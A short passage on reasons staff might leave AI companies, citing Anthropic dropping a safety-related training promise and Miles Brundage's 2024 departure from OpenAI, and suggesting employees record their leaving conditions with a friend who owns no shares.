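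Two possible reasons for leaving an AI company have already arisen in some form. Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, which gives anyone who joined because of that promise a reason to reconsider staying. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, said that limits on what he could publish were one reason he left in 2024. An employee who writes down on joining what would make them leave should give a copy to a friend who owns no shares in the company, and ask the friend to bring it up once a year.
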